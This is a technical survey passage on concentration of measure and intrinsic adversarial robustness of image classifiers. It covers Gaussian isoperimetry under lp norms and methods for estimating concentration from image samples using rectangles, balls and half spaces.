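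Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied the inequality to copies of a single image with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate. Because the noise is Gaussian, they needed no assumption about how photographs are distributed, but they did assume that the noise leaves the true label unchanged. If a classifier errs on a share μ(E) < 1/2 of the copies, the median distance from a copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ(E)). For σ = 0.1 and 1% error, this bound is 0.23, while the noise itself has a length of about 5.5 in the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image.

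This bound applies to typical noisy copies, not to the clean image, which is a single point and could lie farther from the errors. But for a linear classifier, the error region is a half space, and the clean image is also exactly 0.23 from it.

### Two Gaussian classes

Dobriban and colleagues used the inequality to find the most robust classifier for a simple two-class problem. Inputs from one class follow a standard Gaussian shifted to mean m, and inputs from the other follow one shifted to mean −m. Because the classes overlap, an input's label is the class that produced it, and attacks follow the corrupted-instance definition.

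For ℓ2 perturbations shorter than ‖m‖₂, the best classifier is linear. The proof starts with an arbitrary classifier and improves it.

1. Take the inputs that the classifier assigns to the second class. Replace them with a half space that has the same probability under the first class and lies on the far side from m. By the isoperimetric inequality, the chance that an adversary can push a first-class input into this region does not rise. Do the same with the classes exchanged.
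2. The two half spaces now have parallel boundaries, but they may not fit together. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests, implies that they cover the whole space between them. One can therefore trim any overlap until they share a single boundary, and trimming cannot increase either kind of error.

The smallest possible robust risk equals the smallest possible ordinary risk after each mean is moved a distance ε towards the other. If the classes are equally common, the same boundary minimises both risks. If not, different boundaries minimise them. In one of Dobriban and colleagues' examples, ‖m‖₂ = 1, ε = 0.5 and 20% of the inputs come from the first class. By their formulas, the most accurate classifier has an ordinary risk of 11.2% and a robust risk of 20.8%. Shifting its boundary by about 0.7 towards the rarer class lowers the robust risk to 18.6% but raises the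 ordinary risk to 13.7%.

### The ℓp distance to a half space

Under ℓ2, all half spaces with the same probability expand equally when the data follow a standard Gaussian. Under other norms, the expansion depends on the direction of w. To see why, take a point x outside the half space, so that w·x + b > 0, and look for the shortest perturbation z that brings it to the boundary. The perturbation must satisfy

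−w·z ≥ w·x + b.

Hölder's inequality states that |w·z| ≤ ‖w‖q ‖z‖p, where q is the dual exponent, the number with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Therefore ‖z‖p is at least (w·x + b)/‖w‖q. Some perturbation achieves this length for every p, so the ℓp distance from x to the half space is exactly

(w·x + b)/‖w‖q.

The best perturbation depends on the norm:

- Under ℓ∞, q = 1. The adversary changes every coordinate by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers w·x.
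- Under ℓ2, q = 2. The adversary moves straight towards the boundary, along −w.
- Under ℓ1, q = ∞. The adversary spends everything on the coordinate with the largest weight.

Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8) and w·x + b = 1. The ℓ2 distance from x to the boundary is 1, because w has length 1. The ℓ∞ distance is 1/1.4, or about 0.71, because reducing both coordinates by 1/1.4 lowers w·x by (0.6 + 0.8)/1.4 = 1. The ℓ1 distance is 1/0.8 = 1.25, which the adversary achieves by changing only the second coordinate.

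The points within ε of the half space are those with w·x + b ≤ ε‖w‖q. The expansion of a half space is therefore another half space with a parallel boundary. If the data are Gaussian, w·x is a normal variable, and a half space of probability α expands to exactly

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε‖w‖q / sd(w·x)),

where sd is the standard deviation. To find the half space that expands least, one looks for a direction in which the data vary a great deal but ‖w‖q is small.

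### Other covariances and norms

Prescott and colleagues generalised the isoperimetric inequality to Gaussians whose coordinates have different variances or are correlated. The covariance matrix Σ records these variances and correlations. Its square root, Σ^(1/2), is the symmetric matrix with non-negative eigenvalues that gives Σ when multiplied by itself. For any set E of probability α and any p ≥ 2, including p = ∞, they proved that

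μ(E(ε)) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/‖Σ^(1/2)‖p).

Here ‖Σ^(1/2)‖p is the largest factor by which multiplying a vector by Σ^(1/2) can increase its ℓp norm. The proof has two steps.

1. Start with the standard Gaussian. When p ≥ 2, the ℓp norm of a vector is never larger than its ℓ2 norm, so the ℓp ball of radius ε contains the ℓ2 ball of radius ε. The ℓp expansion of a set therefore contains its ℓ2 expansion, and the original inequality still holds as a lower bound.
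2. For a Gaussian with mean θ and covariance Σ, define u = Σ^(−1/2)(x − θ). This change of variables turns x into a standard Gaussian vector and turns E into a new set A with the same probability. Suppose u′ lies within ℓp distance η of A. If we transform back, the distance grows by a factor of at most ‖Σ^(1/2)‖p. With η = ε/‖Σ^(1/2)‖p, the resulting point lies within ε of E. The expansion of E is therefore at least as probable as the η-expansion of A, and step 1 bounds the latter.

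The resulting upper limit on robustness is exact if some set attains the bound, and Prescott and colleagues identified two cases in which a half space does. For the standard Gaussian with p > 2, the half space is axis-aligned, such as {x : x₁ ≤ c}. Its normal vector w has a single non-zero entry, so ‖w‖q equals ‖w‖₂ for every q and the half space expands no more than under ℓ2. For a Gaussian with general covariance Σ and p = 2, w is the eigenvector of Σ with the largest eigenvalue, which is the direction of greatest variation. This fits Gilmer and colleagues' finding on MNIST that a half space cut across a direction of large variation lies far from most images.

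### Norms below ℓ2

The first step of the proof fails when p is below 2, because the ℓp ball of radius ε then lies inside the ℓ2 ball of the same radius. The inequality itself is also false. One counterexample uses the ℓ1 norm, a standard Gaussian with 784 coordinates, and a diagonal half space whose w has every entry equal to 1/28. An ℓ1 expansion of ε moves the boundary by ε times the largest entry of w, so ε = 1 moves it by only 1/28. A half space with 5% of the probability then grows to 5.4%, but the inequality would require at least 25.95%.

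Shrinking the ℓ2 ball until it fits inside the ℓp ball repairs the argument. For p below 2, the ℓp ball of radius ε contains the ℓ2 ball of radius ε·n^(1/2 − 1/p), so this smaller radius replaces ε in the bound. Shafahi and colleagues used the same factor in their theorem for the cube. For the standard Gaussian, the repaired bound is exact because the diagonal half space attains it.

The table compares the norms for a standard Gaussian with 784 coordinates and an error region of probability 5%. The third column gives the smallest perturbation that is certain to bring half of all inputs within reach of an error, whatever the shape of the error region.

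| Norm | Half space that expands least | Perturbation size | Typical distance between two inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Diagonal | 46 | 885 | 5% |
| ℓ2 | Any direction | 1.645 | 39.6 | 4% |
| ℓ∞ | Axis-aligned | 1.645 | 4.7 | 35% |

With 150,528 coordinates, the required perturbation is less than 0.4% of the distance between inputs under ℓ1 and ℓ2, but still about 25% under ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 1.645 can change every coordinate by up to 1.645 standard deviations, which would be perceptible. Relative to the distance between inputs, the standard Gaussian is therefore far less concentrated under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2.

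### How much direction matters under ℓ∞

A classifier's error region need not be the set that expands least. Expanding a half space with ‖w‖₂ = 1 by ε under ℓ∞ moves its boundary by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ ranges from 1 for an axis-aligned half space to √n for a diagonal one. If w points in a random direction, each entry is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√n and has an average absolute value of √(2/(πn)), so ‖w‖₁ ≈ √(2n/π), or about 22 when n = 784.

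With ε = 0.1, an axis-aligned half space containing 5% of the mass of a standard Gaussian expands to contain 6.1%. A half space in a random direction expands to about 72%, and a diagonal one to about 88%. All three start with the same 5% error rate, and under ℓ2 they would all expand to 6.1%.

*Perimeters, uniform enlargement and high dimensions* (Barthe and Huou, 2014) gives a similar result for curved boundaries. Its formula for the initial rate at which a set gains probability under ℓ∞ weights each small piece of the boundary by the ℓ1 norm of the unit vector perpendicular to it. A box with sides parallel to the axes therefore grows at the same initial rate under ℓ∞ as under ℓ2, while a set with slanted boundaries initially grows faster under ℓ∞. Replacing a slanted boundary with a fine staircase of axis-aligned steps does not lower this rate, because the staircase has a correspondingly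 larger surface.

The choice of direction also affects the two-class problem. Dobriban and colleagues found that the best linear classifier against an ℓ∞ adversary "soft-thresholds" the mean m, reducing the size of each entry by ε and ignoring entries smaller than ε. The adversary can erase the difference between the classes in the ignored coordinates, so using them would increase ‖w‖₁ without making the classes easier to separate.

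### The most variable coordinate

Prescott and colleagues left open which sets expand least under ℓ∞ when coordinates are correlated. They noted that it is generally hard to tell whether any set attains their bound, because approximating the matrix norm ‖Σ^(1/2)‖p is computationally intractable for most p. A short calculation, not in their paper, answers the question for ℓ∞.

Let σ_j be the standard deviation of coordinate j, and σ_max the largest of these. The standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations, so

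sd(w·x) ≤ |w₁|σ₁ + … + |w_n|σ_n ≤ ‖w‖₁ σ_max.

The expansion formula for half spaces contains the term ε‖w‖₁/sd(w·x), which is at least ε/σ_max. It equals ε/σ_max when w selects the coordinate with the largest standard deviation, σ_max. The best half space therefore thresholds that coordinate alone, however strongly it is correlated with the others.

No other kind of set can do better. Apply the same change of variables as before, but use ℓ2 distance for the transformed set A. Let v be a perturbation with ‖v‖₂ ≤ ε/σ_max. Row j of Σ^(1/2) has length σ_j, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality coordinate j of Σ^(1/2)v is at most σ_j‖v‖₂ in size, which is at most ε. The ℓ∞ expansion of E by ε therefore contains everything that comes from the ℓ2 expansion of A by ε/σ_max. The ordinary isoperimetric inequality bounds the probability of the latter, so for every Gaussian under ℓ∞

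h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/σ_max).

This also has a geometric explanation. *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces of Gaussian priors* (2008) presents an inequality of Borell's in which the ellipsoid {Σu : uᵀΣu ≤ 1} determines how a Gaussian concentrates. This ellipsoid extends a distance σ_j along coordinate j, so the smallest ℓ∞ ball centered at the origin that contains it has radius σ_max.

The exact formula can differ greatly from Prescott and colleagues' bound. Suppose 784 coordinates each have standard deviation 1 and every pair has correlation 0.5. Then ‖Σ^(1/2)‖∞ is about 19.8. For α = 0.05 and ε = 1, their theorem guarantees an expansion to only 5.5%, but the true minimum is 25.95%, the same as for independent coordinates. Under their theorem, a classifier with 5% error could be 94.5% robust, but the true limit is 74.05%. Neighbouring pixels in images are strongly correlated, so this gap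 would matter if one fitted a Gaussian to image data and used the theorem to bound robustness.

At the perturbation sizes commonly used for images, even the exact formula allows high robustness. Suppose the most variable coordinate of a Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.25, and ε = 8/255, about an eighth of that. An error region with probability 5% can then expand to as little as 6.4%, so intrinsic robustness is 93.6%. Adding more coordinates does not change this if none has a standard deviation above 0.25.

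Yet a classifier with the same error rate on such data could have almost no robustness. If the data had 3,072 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the errors filled a half space in a random direction, more than 99.9% of inputs would lie within 8/255 of an error.

### The uniform cube

A slab defined by a single coordinate also shows why the cube theorem guarantees so little for ℓ∞. Under the uniform distribution on [0, 1]ⁿ, the slab {x : x₁ ≤ α} has probability α, and its ε-expansion has probability min(α + ε, 1) in any dimension. When ε = 8/255, a slab that fills half the cube expands to only 53.1% of it, so no theorem that covers every set of probability one half can guarantee more than that.

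Shafahi and colleagues derived their theorem from the Gaussian inequality. If one applies Φ to each coordinate of a standard Gaussian vector, the result is uniformly distributed on the cube. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), about 0.4, so the map multiplies distances by at most 0.4. A perturbation of size ε on the cube is therefore worth at least √(2π)·ε, or about 2.5ε, on the Gaussian side. For p ≥ 2, a set of volume α must expand to at least

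Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + √(2π)·ε).

For α = 0.5 and ε = 8/255, this is also 53.1%. The slope of Φ is greatest at 0, which corresponds to the middle of the cube, where the slab has its boundary, so the bound is almost exact for small ε.

The same slab also expands by ε under ℓ2, so the cube theorem is stronger for ℓ2 only because ε can reasonably be larger in that norm.

For smaller error regions, some sets on the cube expand less than half spaces. With α = 0.05 and ε = 8/255, the slab expands to 8.1%. The region where three given coordinates are each below 0.368 also has a volume of 5%, but it expands to only 0.400³, or 6.4%. The Gaussian argument shows that no set of this volume can expand to less than 5.9%, so h(0.05, 8/255) lies between 5.9% and 6.4% on any cube with at least three dimensions.

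Whether axis-aligned half spaces are optimal under ℓ∞ thus depends on the distribution. *Large Deviations Principle for Isoperimetry and Its Equivalence to Nonlinear Log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2025) credits Bobkov with necessary and sufficient conditions for products of log-concave distributions, a family that includes the normal, uniform and logistic distributions. In the version that Barthe and Huou give for symmetric distributions, J(t) is the density of one coordinate at the point below which a share t of its probability lies. The condition is

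J(ab) ≤ aJ(b) + bJ(a)

for all a and b between 0 and 1. The logistic distribution has J(t) = t(1 − t) and satisfies it. The uniform distribution has J(t) = 1 for t strictly between 0 and 1, so the condition fails whenever a + b is below 1. For data that are not Gaussian, some other set may therefore expand less than the best half space.

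## Estimating concentration from samples with rectangles and balls

Nobody has an exact formula for h when the inputs are photographs, so in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar and colleagues set out to estimate h from a collection of images. This is difficult because h is defined in terms of the input distribution μ, and researchers have only a sample from it. Even if they knew μ fully, no computer could search through every set of probability at least α.

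Their remedy was to replace μ with the sample and to search only a restricted family of sets, G. Let μ̂(E) be the share of the m sampled images that lie in the set E. The estimate is then

ĥ(α, ε, G) = the smallest μ̂(E(ε)) over all sets E in G with μ̂(E) ≥ α.

Let h(α, ε, G) be the same minimum with true probabilities in place of sample shares. It is never below h(α, ε), because it ranges over fewer sets. Restricting the search to G also stops it from picking out isolated images.

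### The generalisation theorem

How close ĥ is to h(α, ε, G) depends on how reliably a sample reflects the sets in the family. A complexity penalty φ(m, δ) is an upper bound on the probability that, in a sample of m images, the share in at least one set of the family differs from that set's true probability by δ or more. Let φ_ε(m, δ) be the same kind of bound for the expansions of the sets. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − 2(φ(m, δ) + φ_ε(m, δ)),

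h(α − δ, ε, G) − δ ≤ ĥ(α, ε, G) ≤ h(α + δ, ε, G) + δ.

To see why, suppose that the sample misjudges every set and every expansion by less than δ.

1. Take the set that has the smallest expansion on the sample. Its sample share is at least α, so its true probability is at least α − δ, and its expansion has a true probability of at least h(α − δ, ε, G). The sample share of the expansion is at most δ lower. This gives the left-hand inequality.
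2. Take the set with the smallest true expansion among those of probability at least α + δ. Its sample share is at least α, so it is one of the candidates for ĥ, and the sample share of its expansion is at most h(α + δ, ε, G) + δ. This gives the right-hand inequality.

### Simple sets with complicated expansions

A complexity penalty usually comes from a family's VC dimension, the largest number of points from which its sets can pick out every possible subset. If the VC dimension is low, the penalty is small once the sample is large. But the theorem also needs a small penalty for the expansions of the sets, and a simple family can have very complicated expansions.

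Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed an extreme case from k points, the centres, spaced so far apart that their ε-balls do not overlap. Each of the 2^k subsets of the centres has its own error set, which consists of one point within ε of each centre in the subset. No two error sets share a point. Splitting a pair of points in all four ways would require one error set that contains both points and another that contains only one of them. Disjoint sets cannot do this, so the VC dimension of the error sets is at most 1. Yet the ε-expansion of each error set contains the centres in its subset and no others, so the expansions pick out every subset of the centres and have VC dimension at least k.

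A small change to this construction makes an estimate of h far too low. Suppose 1,000 centres share 95% of the probability equally, and the other 5% lies in a distant block that belongs to every error set. Suppose also that the family contains only the error sets with at least 500 chosen centres. Each of them expands to at least 52.5%. But a sample of 300 images includes at most 300 centres, so the family contains a set whose 500 chosen centres are all outside the sample. The only sampled images in that set's expansion are those in the block, so the estimate is about 5%.

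*PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (2018) proves that an adversary can raise or lower the VC dimension, depending on the family, but leaves it unchanged for half spaces. Under ℓ2, expanding a union of T balls by ε also gives a union of T balls, because each ball becomes a larger ball. For ℓ∞, Mahloujifar and colleagues used the region outside T rectangles (boxes with sides parallel to the axes). Expanding this region by ε shrinks each rectangle by ε on every side, which leaves the region outside T smaller rectangles. If the rectangles touch or overlap, the true expansion can be smaller. The VC dimension of either family is at most of order nT log T.

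A neural network can also define an error region, and networks are flexible enough to approximate any set. When Mahloujifar and colleagues tried this, results on the images used for the search differed greatly from those on new images. Researchers had complexity penalties for the regions that networks define, but not for the expansions of those regions. *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) has since narrowed this gap by proving a bound for deep networks under attack. The bound matches the best one known without an attack, except that it uses the size of the perturbed inputs. It still grows with the product of the layers' norms, so it does not guarantee a reliable estimate for a large network.

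Computing the expansion of a large network's error region exactly is also impractical. One would have to attack each image, and because attacks can miss errors, the estimate could be too low. With rectangles or balls, a simple distance calculation is enough.

Robust learning can succeed even when the expansions are complicated. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved that in the worst case it needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, whatever perturbations the adversary uses. However, their classifier takes a vote among many members of the family, each trained on a random selection of the examples. A method that picks the single set with the smallest expansion on the sample has no such guarantee.

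### The convergence theorem

With a fixed family, ĥ approaches h(α, ε, G) as the sample grows, but h(α, ε, G) may be well above h(α, ε). Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore let the number of shapes, T, grow along with the sample. Their convergence theorem states that ĥ(α, ε, G(T)) tends to h(α, ε) with probability 1 if h is continuous in α at the chosen value and four conditions hold:

- The complexity penalties of the families G(T), added up over all T, have a finite sum.
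- The penalties of their expansions also have a finite sum.
- The tolerance δ, which may depend on T, tends to zero.
- h(α, ε, G(T)) tends to h(α, ε), which means that the shapes can eventually imitate any set.

Because the sums are finite, the generalisation bound fails for only finitely many values of T. Neural networks satisfy the last condition, but nobody had shown that they satisfy the condition on expansions.

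For rectangles and balls, T⁴ images are enough for T shapes. The penalty is roughly 8·exp(nT log T log m − mδ²/128). If δ = 1/T, the negative term is m/(128T²), which must grow faster than nT log T log m. This requires m to grow somewhat faster than T³, as T⁴ does. A sample of T² images also works if δ shrinks more slowly than 1/T, but convergence is slower.

The theorem concerns a limit and gives no useful accuracy at realistic sample sizes. It guarantees nothing while the penalty is above 1. With 3,072 coordinates per image, 40 rectangles and δ = 0.05, the penalty stays above 1 until the sample reaches roughly 600 billion images, compared with the 60,000 in CIFAR-10.

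The published estimates do not rely on either theorem. The researchers used training images to search for a set, then counted how many test images fell in the set and in its expansion. If the test images played no part in the choice of set, the resulting shares are ordinary sample proportions. With 10,000 test images, a share of 18% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. A conference reviewer of Mahloujifar and colleagues' paper made this point and later reported that the researchers agreed. Mahloujifar and colleagues added that the theory had helped them choose a family of sets simple enough to limit overfitting. However, they chose T by comparing results on the test images, which slightly biases the estimates downward.

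### Rectangles around dense clusters

Finding the best T rectangles exactly is a combinatorial problem, so Mahloujifar and colleagues used a heuristic for ℓ∞. An error region near a dense cluster of images would soon include the cluster as it expanded. They therefore covered the dense clusters with rectangles and placed the error region outside them.

1. For each training image, measure the ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates) to its 50th nearest neighbour. Rank the images from the shortest distance to the longest, so that those in dense areas come first.
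2. Take the densest share q of the images and divide them into T clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
3. Draw the smallest rectangle that covers each cluster and has the same centre.
4. Widen every rectangle by ε on each side. The error region is everything outside the widened rectangles.
5. Count the training images outside the widened rectangles, which gives the risk, and those outside the original rectangles, which gives the adversarial risk.
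6. Repeat with different values of q. Covering more images lowers both risks, so a binary search looks for the largest q that keeps the risk at α or above.

In one dimension, suppose a cluster runs from 0.3 to 0.6 and ε = 0.1. The widened rectangle runs from 0.2 to 0.7, and the errors are the inputs below 0.2 or above 0.7. An adversary can reach an error from any input outside the original interval, so the difference between the two risks comes from the inputs between 0.2 and 0.3 and between 0.6 and 0.7.

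For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 40 rectangles, computing the neighbour distances took 76 minutes on a server with 32 processors, and the search took about two hours. The table gives averages over ten runs and also covers Fashion-MNIST (small grey-scale pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The researchers set α to 0.01 for MNIST and 0.05 for the others, close to the error rates of the best classifiers.

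| Dataset | ε (ℓ∞) | Rectangles | Error region, test images | Expansion, training images | Expansion, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 5 | 1.23% | 3.65% | 3.64% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 10 | 1.11% | 5.76% | 5.89% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 10 | 1.15% | 7.34% | 7.24% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 10 | 1.21% | 9.89% | 9.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 10 | 5.72% | 7.29% | 8.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 20 | 6.05% | 11.43% | 13.66% |
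| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 40 | 5.94% | 13.69% | 18.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 75 | 5.28% | 19.77% | 28.83% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 10 | 6.13% | 17.46% | 18.87% |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 10 | 8.55% | 8.88% | 13.82% |

Apart from sampling error, the last column gives upper bounds on h, and therefore lower bounds on intrinsic robustness. For CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the lower bound is 71%. A reviewer misread this as an upper bound, concluding that a classifier with about 6% error cannot be more than 71% robust.

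On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the expansion contains 13.69% of the training images but 18.13% of the test images, which is a sign of overfitting. This is probably because the rectangles fit the training images tightly. The most extreme pixel values in a cluster set the edges of its rectangle, and a new image falls outside if even one of its 3,072 values is more extreme. With more rectangles, each cluster has fewer images and the fit is tighter. The gap between training and test images grows from 0.8 percentage points with 10 rectangles to 9.1 with 75, although ε also differs between these rows. Mahloujifar and colleagues also found that overfitting grew with the number of rectangles, T, when ε was fixed. On SVHN, the error region contained 8.55% of the test images and 5.15% of the training images even before expansion.

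MNIST shows no such gap, but the same reviewer warned that it may be a degenerate case under ℓ∞. Since most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, a classifier can round every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying the image. A perturbation of 0.3 then changes only the few pixels that were grey. If such a classifier is accurate and robust, its error region barely expands, and h is much lower than 7.24%.

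### Greedy placement of balls

For ℓ2, the error region is a union of T balls, each centred on a training image. The algorithm places the balls one at a time. For every possible centre and a range of radii, it counts the images that the ball would add to the error region and the images that it would add to the expansion. It then chooses the ball with the smallest value of the second count minus the first.

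The range of radii ensures that the balls together cover a share α. With 50,000 training images, α = 0.05 and T = 5, the balls have to cover 2,500 images, so the first must cover at least 500 and at most 2,500. The best choice for one ball may leave poor options for the next, so the final union may not be the best possible. The procedure is also slow for large collections, because the work grows with the square of the number of images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) later adapted it to ℓ∞ by using cubes in place of balls.

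Mahloujifar and colleagues multiplied each ℓ∞ size by √(n/π) to get an ℓ2 size, so that the ℓ2 ball and the ℓ∞ cube would have roughly the same volume. On CIFAR-10, 4/255 becomes 0.4905, close to the customary ℓ2 size of 0.5. For comparison, they also ran Gilmer and colleagues' half-space search, whose regions started slightly larger, at 1.18% on MNIST and 5.27% on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | ε (ℓ2) | Balls | Error region, test images | Expansion, test images | Expansion of half space |
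|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.58 | 20 | 1.07% | 2.19% | 3.92% |
| MNIST | 3.16 | 20 | 1.02% | 4.15% | 9.73% |
| MNIST | 4.74 | 20 | 1.07% | 10.09% | 23.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2453 | 5 | 5.16% | 5.53% | 5.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4905 | 5 | 5.14% | 5.83% | 5.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9810 | 5 | 5.12% | 6.56% | 6.47% |

The balls expand about half as much as the half spaces on MNIST, while on CIFAR-10 the two expand by nearly the same amount. On Fashion-MNIST, a region of 4.99% expanded to 16.23% at ε = 3.16. On SVHN, a region of 7.56% expanded to 8.94% at ε = 0.9381.

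The CIFAR-10 results under ℓ2 nearly determine h. At ε = 0.4905, h must lie between the measure of the error region, 5.14%, and that of its expansion, 5.83%, apart from sampling error. For a classifier with this error rate, concentration therefore makes at most about 0.7 percentage points of additional adversarial risk unavoidable. The ℓ∞ bounds on h at 8/255 are much looser, at 5.94% and 18.13%.

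Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration of measure is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they found a region with measure 14.22% whose expansion has measure 29.21%. By comparison, a network trained by Mądry and colleagues with 12.7% ordinary error failed on 52.96% of images under attack. Better classifiers may be possible, or something other than concentration may prevent learning algorithms from finding them.

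### Sources of error in the estimate

To judge how far an estimate may be from h, Prescott and colleagues split the difference into three parts. If E is the set that the search returns, h(α, ε) − μ̂(E(ε)) is the sum of:

- the modelling error, h(α, ε) − h(α, ε, G), which arises because the family may not contain the best set
- the finite-sample error, h(α, ε, G) − ĥ(α, ε, G), which arises because the sample differs from the distribution
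- the optimisation error, ĥ(α, ε, G) − μ̂(E(ε)), which arises because the search may miss the best set in the family.

The modelling and optimisation errors are never positive, so they can only make the estimate too high. The count on test images matters because the finite-sample error can also make the estimate too low, as in the variation on Montasser and colleagues' construction.

A larger T reduces the modelling error but makes the other two errors harder to control. The rectangle and ball methods need on the order of nT log n log T/δ² images to keep the finite-sample error below δ. Each additional shape also gives the search more positions and sizes to choose from and makes it slower. Prescott and colleagues did not run the rectangle method on samples of different sizes for CIFAR-10 at 16/255, because they estimated it would take at least ten days.

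They also tested the rectangle method on 30,000 samples from a 784-dimensional standard Gaussian, for which h is known exactly. With α = 0.05 and ε = 1 under ℓ∞, the true value of h is 25.95%, but the method returned a region of measure 6.21% whose expansion had measure 89.75%. With α = 0.5, the true value is 84.13%, and the method found no region whose expansion had measure below 100%.

A short calculation, not in their paper, suggests why. About 5% of inputs fall outside a cube centred on the origin whose sides lie 3.99 from the centre. Moving every side inwards by 1 raises this to about 89%, because an input now falls outside if any of its 784 coordinates exceeds 2.99 in size. If half of the inputs start outside the cube, the same step leaves only about one in eight million inside. These figures are very close to those from the rectangle method.

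The overestimate comes from the algorithm's search rather than from the family of sets. A rectangle with one side at x₁ = −1.645 and all its other sides very far away leaves 5% of inputs outside. The region outside it is almost exactly the best half space and expands to about 25.95%, so the modelling error is close to zero. The algorithm never tries this rectangle because it always draws the smallest rectangle around a cluster, which fits the data tightly on every side. It treats the 3,072 coordinates of CIFAR-10 images in the same way, so the 18.13% at 8/255 is probably well above h too.

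## Estimating concentration from samples with half spaces

A half space has only one flat side, so it avoids the tight fit that caused problems for the rectangle method on Gaussian data. Gilmer and colleagues used a half space to study MNIST in 2018, and Prescott and colleagues turned the idea into an estimator for any ℓp norm in 2021. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the estimator lowered the best upper bound on h from 18.13% to 6.28%, for an error region of about 5%.

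### The first half space on MNIST

Gilmer and colleagues' half space limits what any theorem based only on the error rate could prove about MNIST. To set that limit, the half space had to contain about 1% of new images as well as 1% of the images they used to choose it.

To find such a region, they used principal component analysis, which describes data by a set of perpendicular directions. The first principal component is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all those before it. On MNIST, the first 100 of the 784 components account for most of the variation. Gilmer and colleagues set w to the first component and chose b so that 1% of the training images fell in the half space. From the test images, they estimated that the half space again had probability 1% and that its average ℓ2 distance from the data was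 6.59.

An ordinary network with a similar error rate had an average distance of only 1.3. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks came much closer to the half space's result, with 1.4% error and an average distance of about 5.0. Gilmer and colleagues expected the true distance to be somewhat smaller because an attack may miss the nearest error.

The value of h depends on the images near the region, so the average distance does not determine it. In the measurements by Mahloujifar and colleagues, such a half space contained 23.40% of the test images after an expansion of 4.74, although the average distance was 6.59.

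### The optimisation problem

Prescott and colleagues search for the half space with the smallest expansion. By the distance formula for half spaces, an image x lies within ε of {x : w·x + b ≤ 0} exactly when w·x + b ≤ ε‖w‖q. Given m images x₁, …, x_m, the problem is therefore to choose w and b so as to

minimise the number of images with w·x_i + b ≤ ε‖w‖q,

while at least αm images satisfy w·x_i + b ≤ 0 and ‖w‖₂ = 1.

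The last condition only fixes the scale, since doubling both w and b describes the same half space.

Once we know w, we can find the best b by computing the projection w·x_i of every image and sorting the results. The half space should contain no more images than it has to, so we set −b to the α-quantile of the projections, the value below which a share α of them falls. With 30,000 images and α = 0.05, −b is the 1,500th smallest projection. The expansion then contains every image whose projection is at most −b + ε‖w‖q, which we can count exactly.

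Choosing w is the hard part. The count changes in jumps as w turns, so it has no useful gradient, and 3,072 dimensions contain too many directions to try them all.

### Variance along w and the size of ‖w‖q

The expansion adds the images whose projections fall in a band of width ε‖w‖q just beyond the boundary. Few images fall there if the band is narrow and the projections are widely spread, so a good direction w has a large standard deviation of w·x and a small ‖w‖q, as with Gaussian data.

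Under ℓ2 the band has the same width for every w, so only the spread matters, and the first principal component is the natural choice. Under ℓ∞ the band has width ε‖w‖₁, and ‖w‖₁ can be as large as √n, or about 55 on CIFAR-10. (The appendix to Prescott and colleagues' paper prints the ℓ∞ norm of w at this point where it should have the ℓ1 norm. A vector of ℓ2 length 1 never has an ℓ∞ norm above 1.)

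A Gaussian example, not in the paper, shows how the norm changes the best direction. As a crude model of colour photographs, suppose 3,072 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 0.25 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The first principal component gives all coordinates equal weight, so it measures the overall brightness of the image. The table shows how far a half space with 5% of the probability expands.

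| Direction of w | Standard deviation of w·x | ‖w‖₁ | Expansion, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | Expansion, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 9.80 | 55.4 | 5.5% | 7.1% |
| Another component, with random entries | 0.18 | 44.2 | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| A single coordinate | 0.25 | 1 | 64% | 6.4% |

Under ℓ2 the brightness direction is by far the best of the three. Under ℓ∞ the single coordinate is slightly better, because its small ‖w‖₁ more than makes up for its small standard deviation.

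### Tilting principal components towards an axis

Prescott and colleagues' search starts from each principal component v and moves it in stages towards a coordinate axis. At stage s, it raises the absolute value of each entry of v to the power s, restores the original signs and rescales the result to length 1. Large entries gain on small ones, so w approaches the axis on which v has its largest entry. For v = (0.6, 0.8), the stages look like this:

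| Power s | w | ‖w‖₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.40 |
| 2 | (0.49, 0.87) | 1.36 |
| 4 | (0.30, 0.95) | 1.26 |
| 8 | (0.10, 1.00) | 1.09 |

The whole procedure has three steps.

1. Compute the principal components of the training images.
2. For every component and every power, form w, set b from the α-quantile and count the training images in the expansion.
3. Keep the half space with the smallest count.

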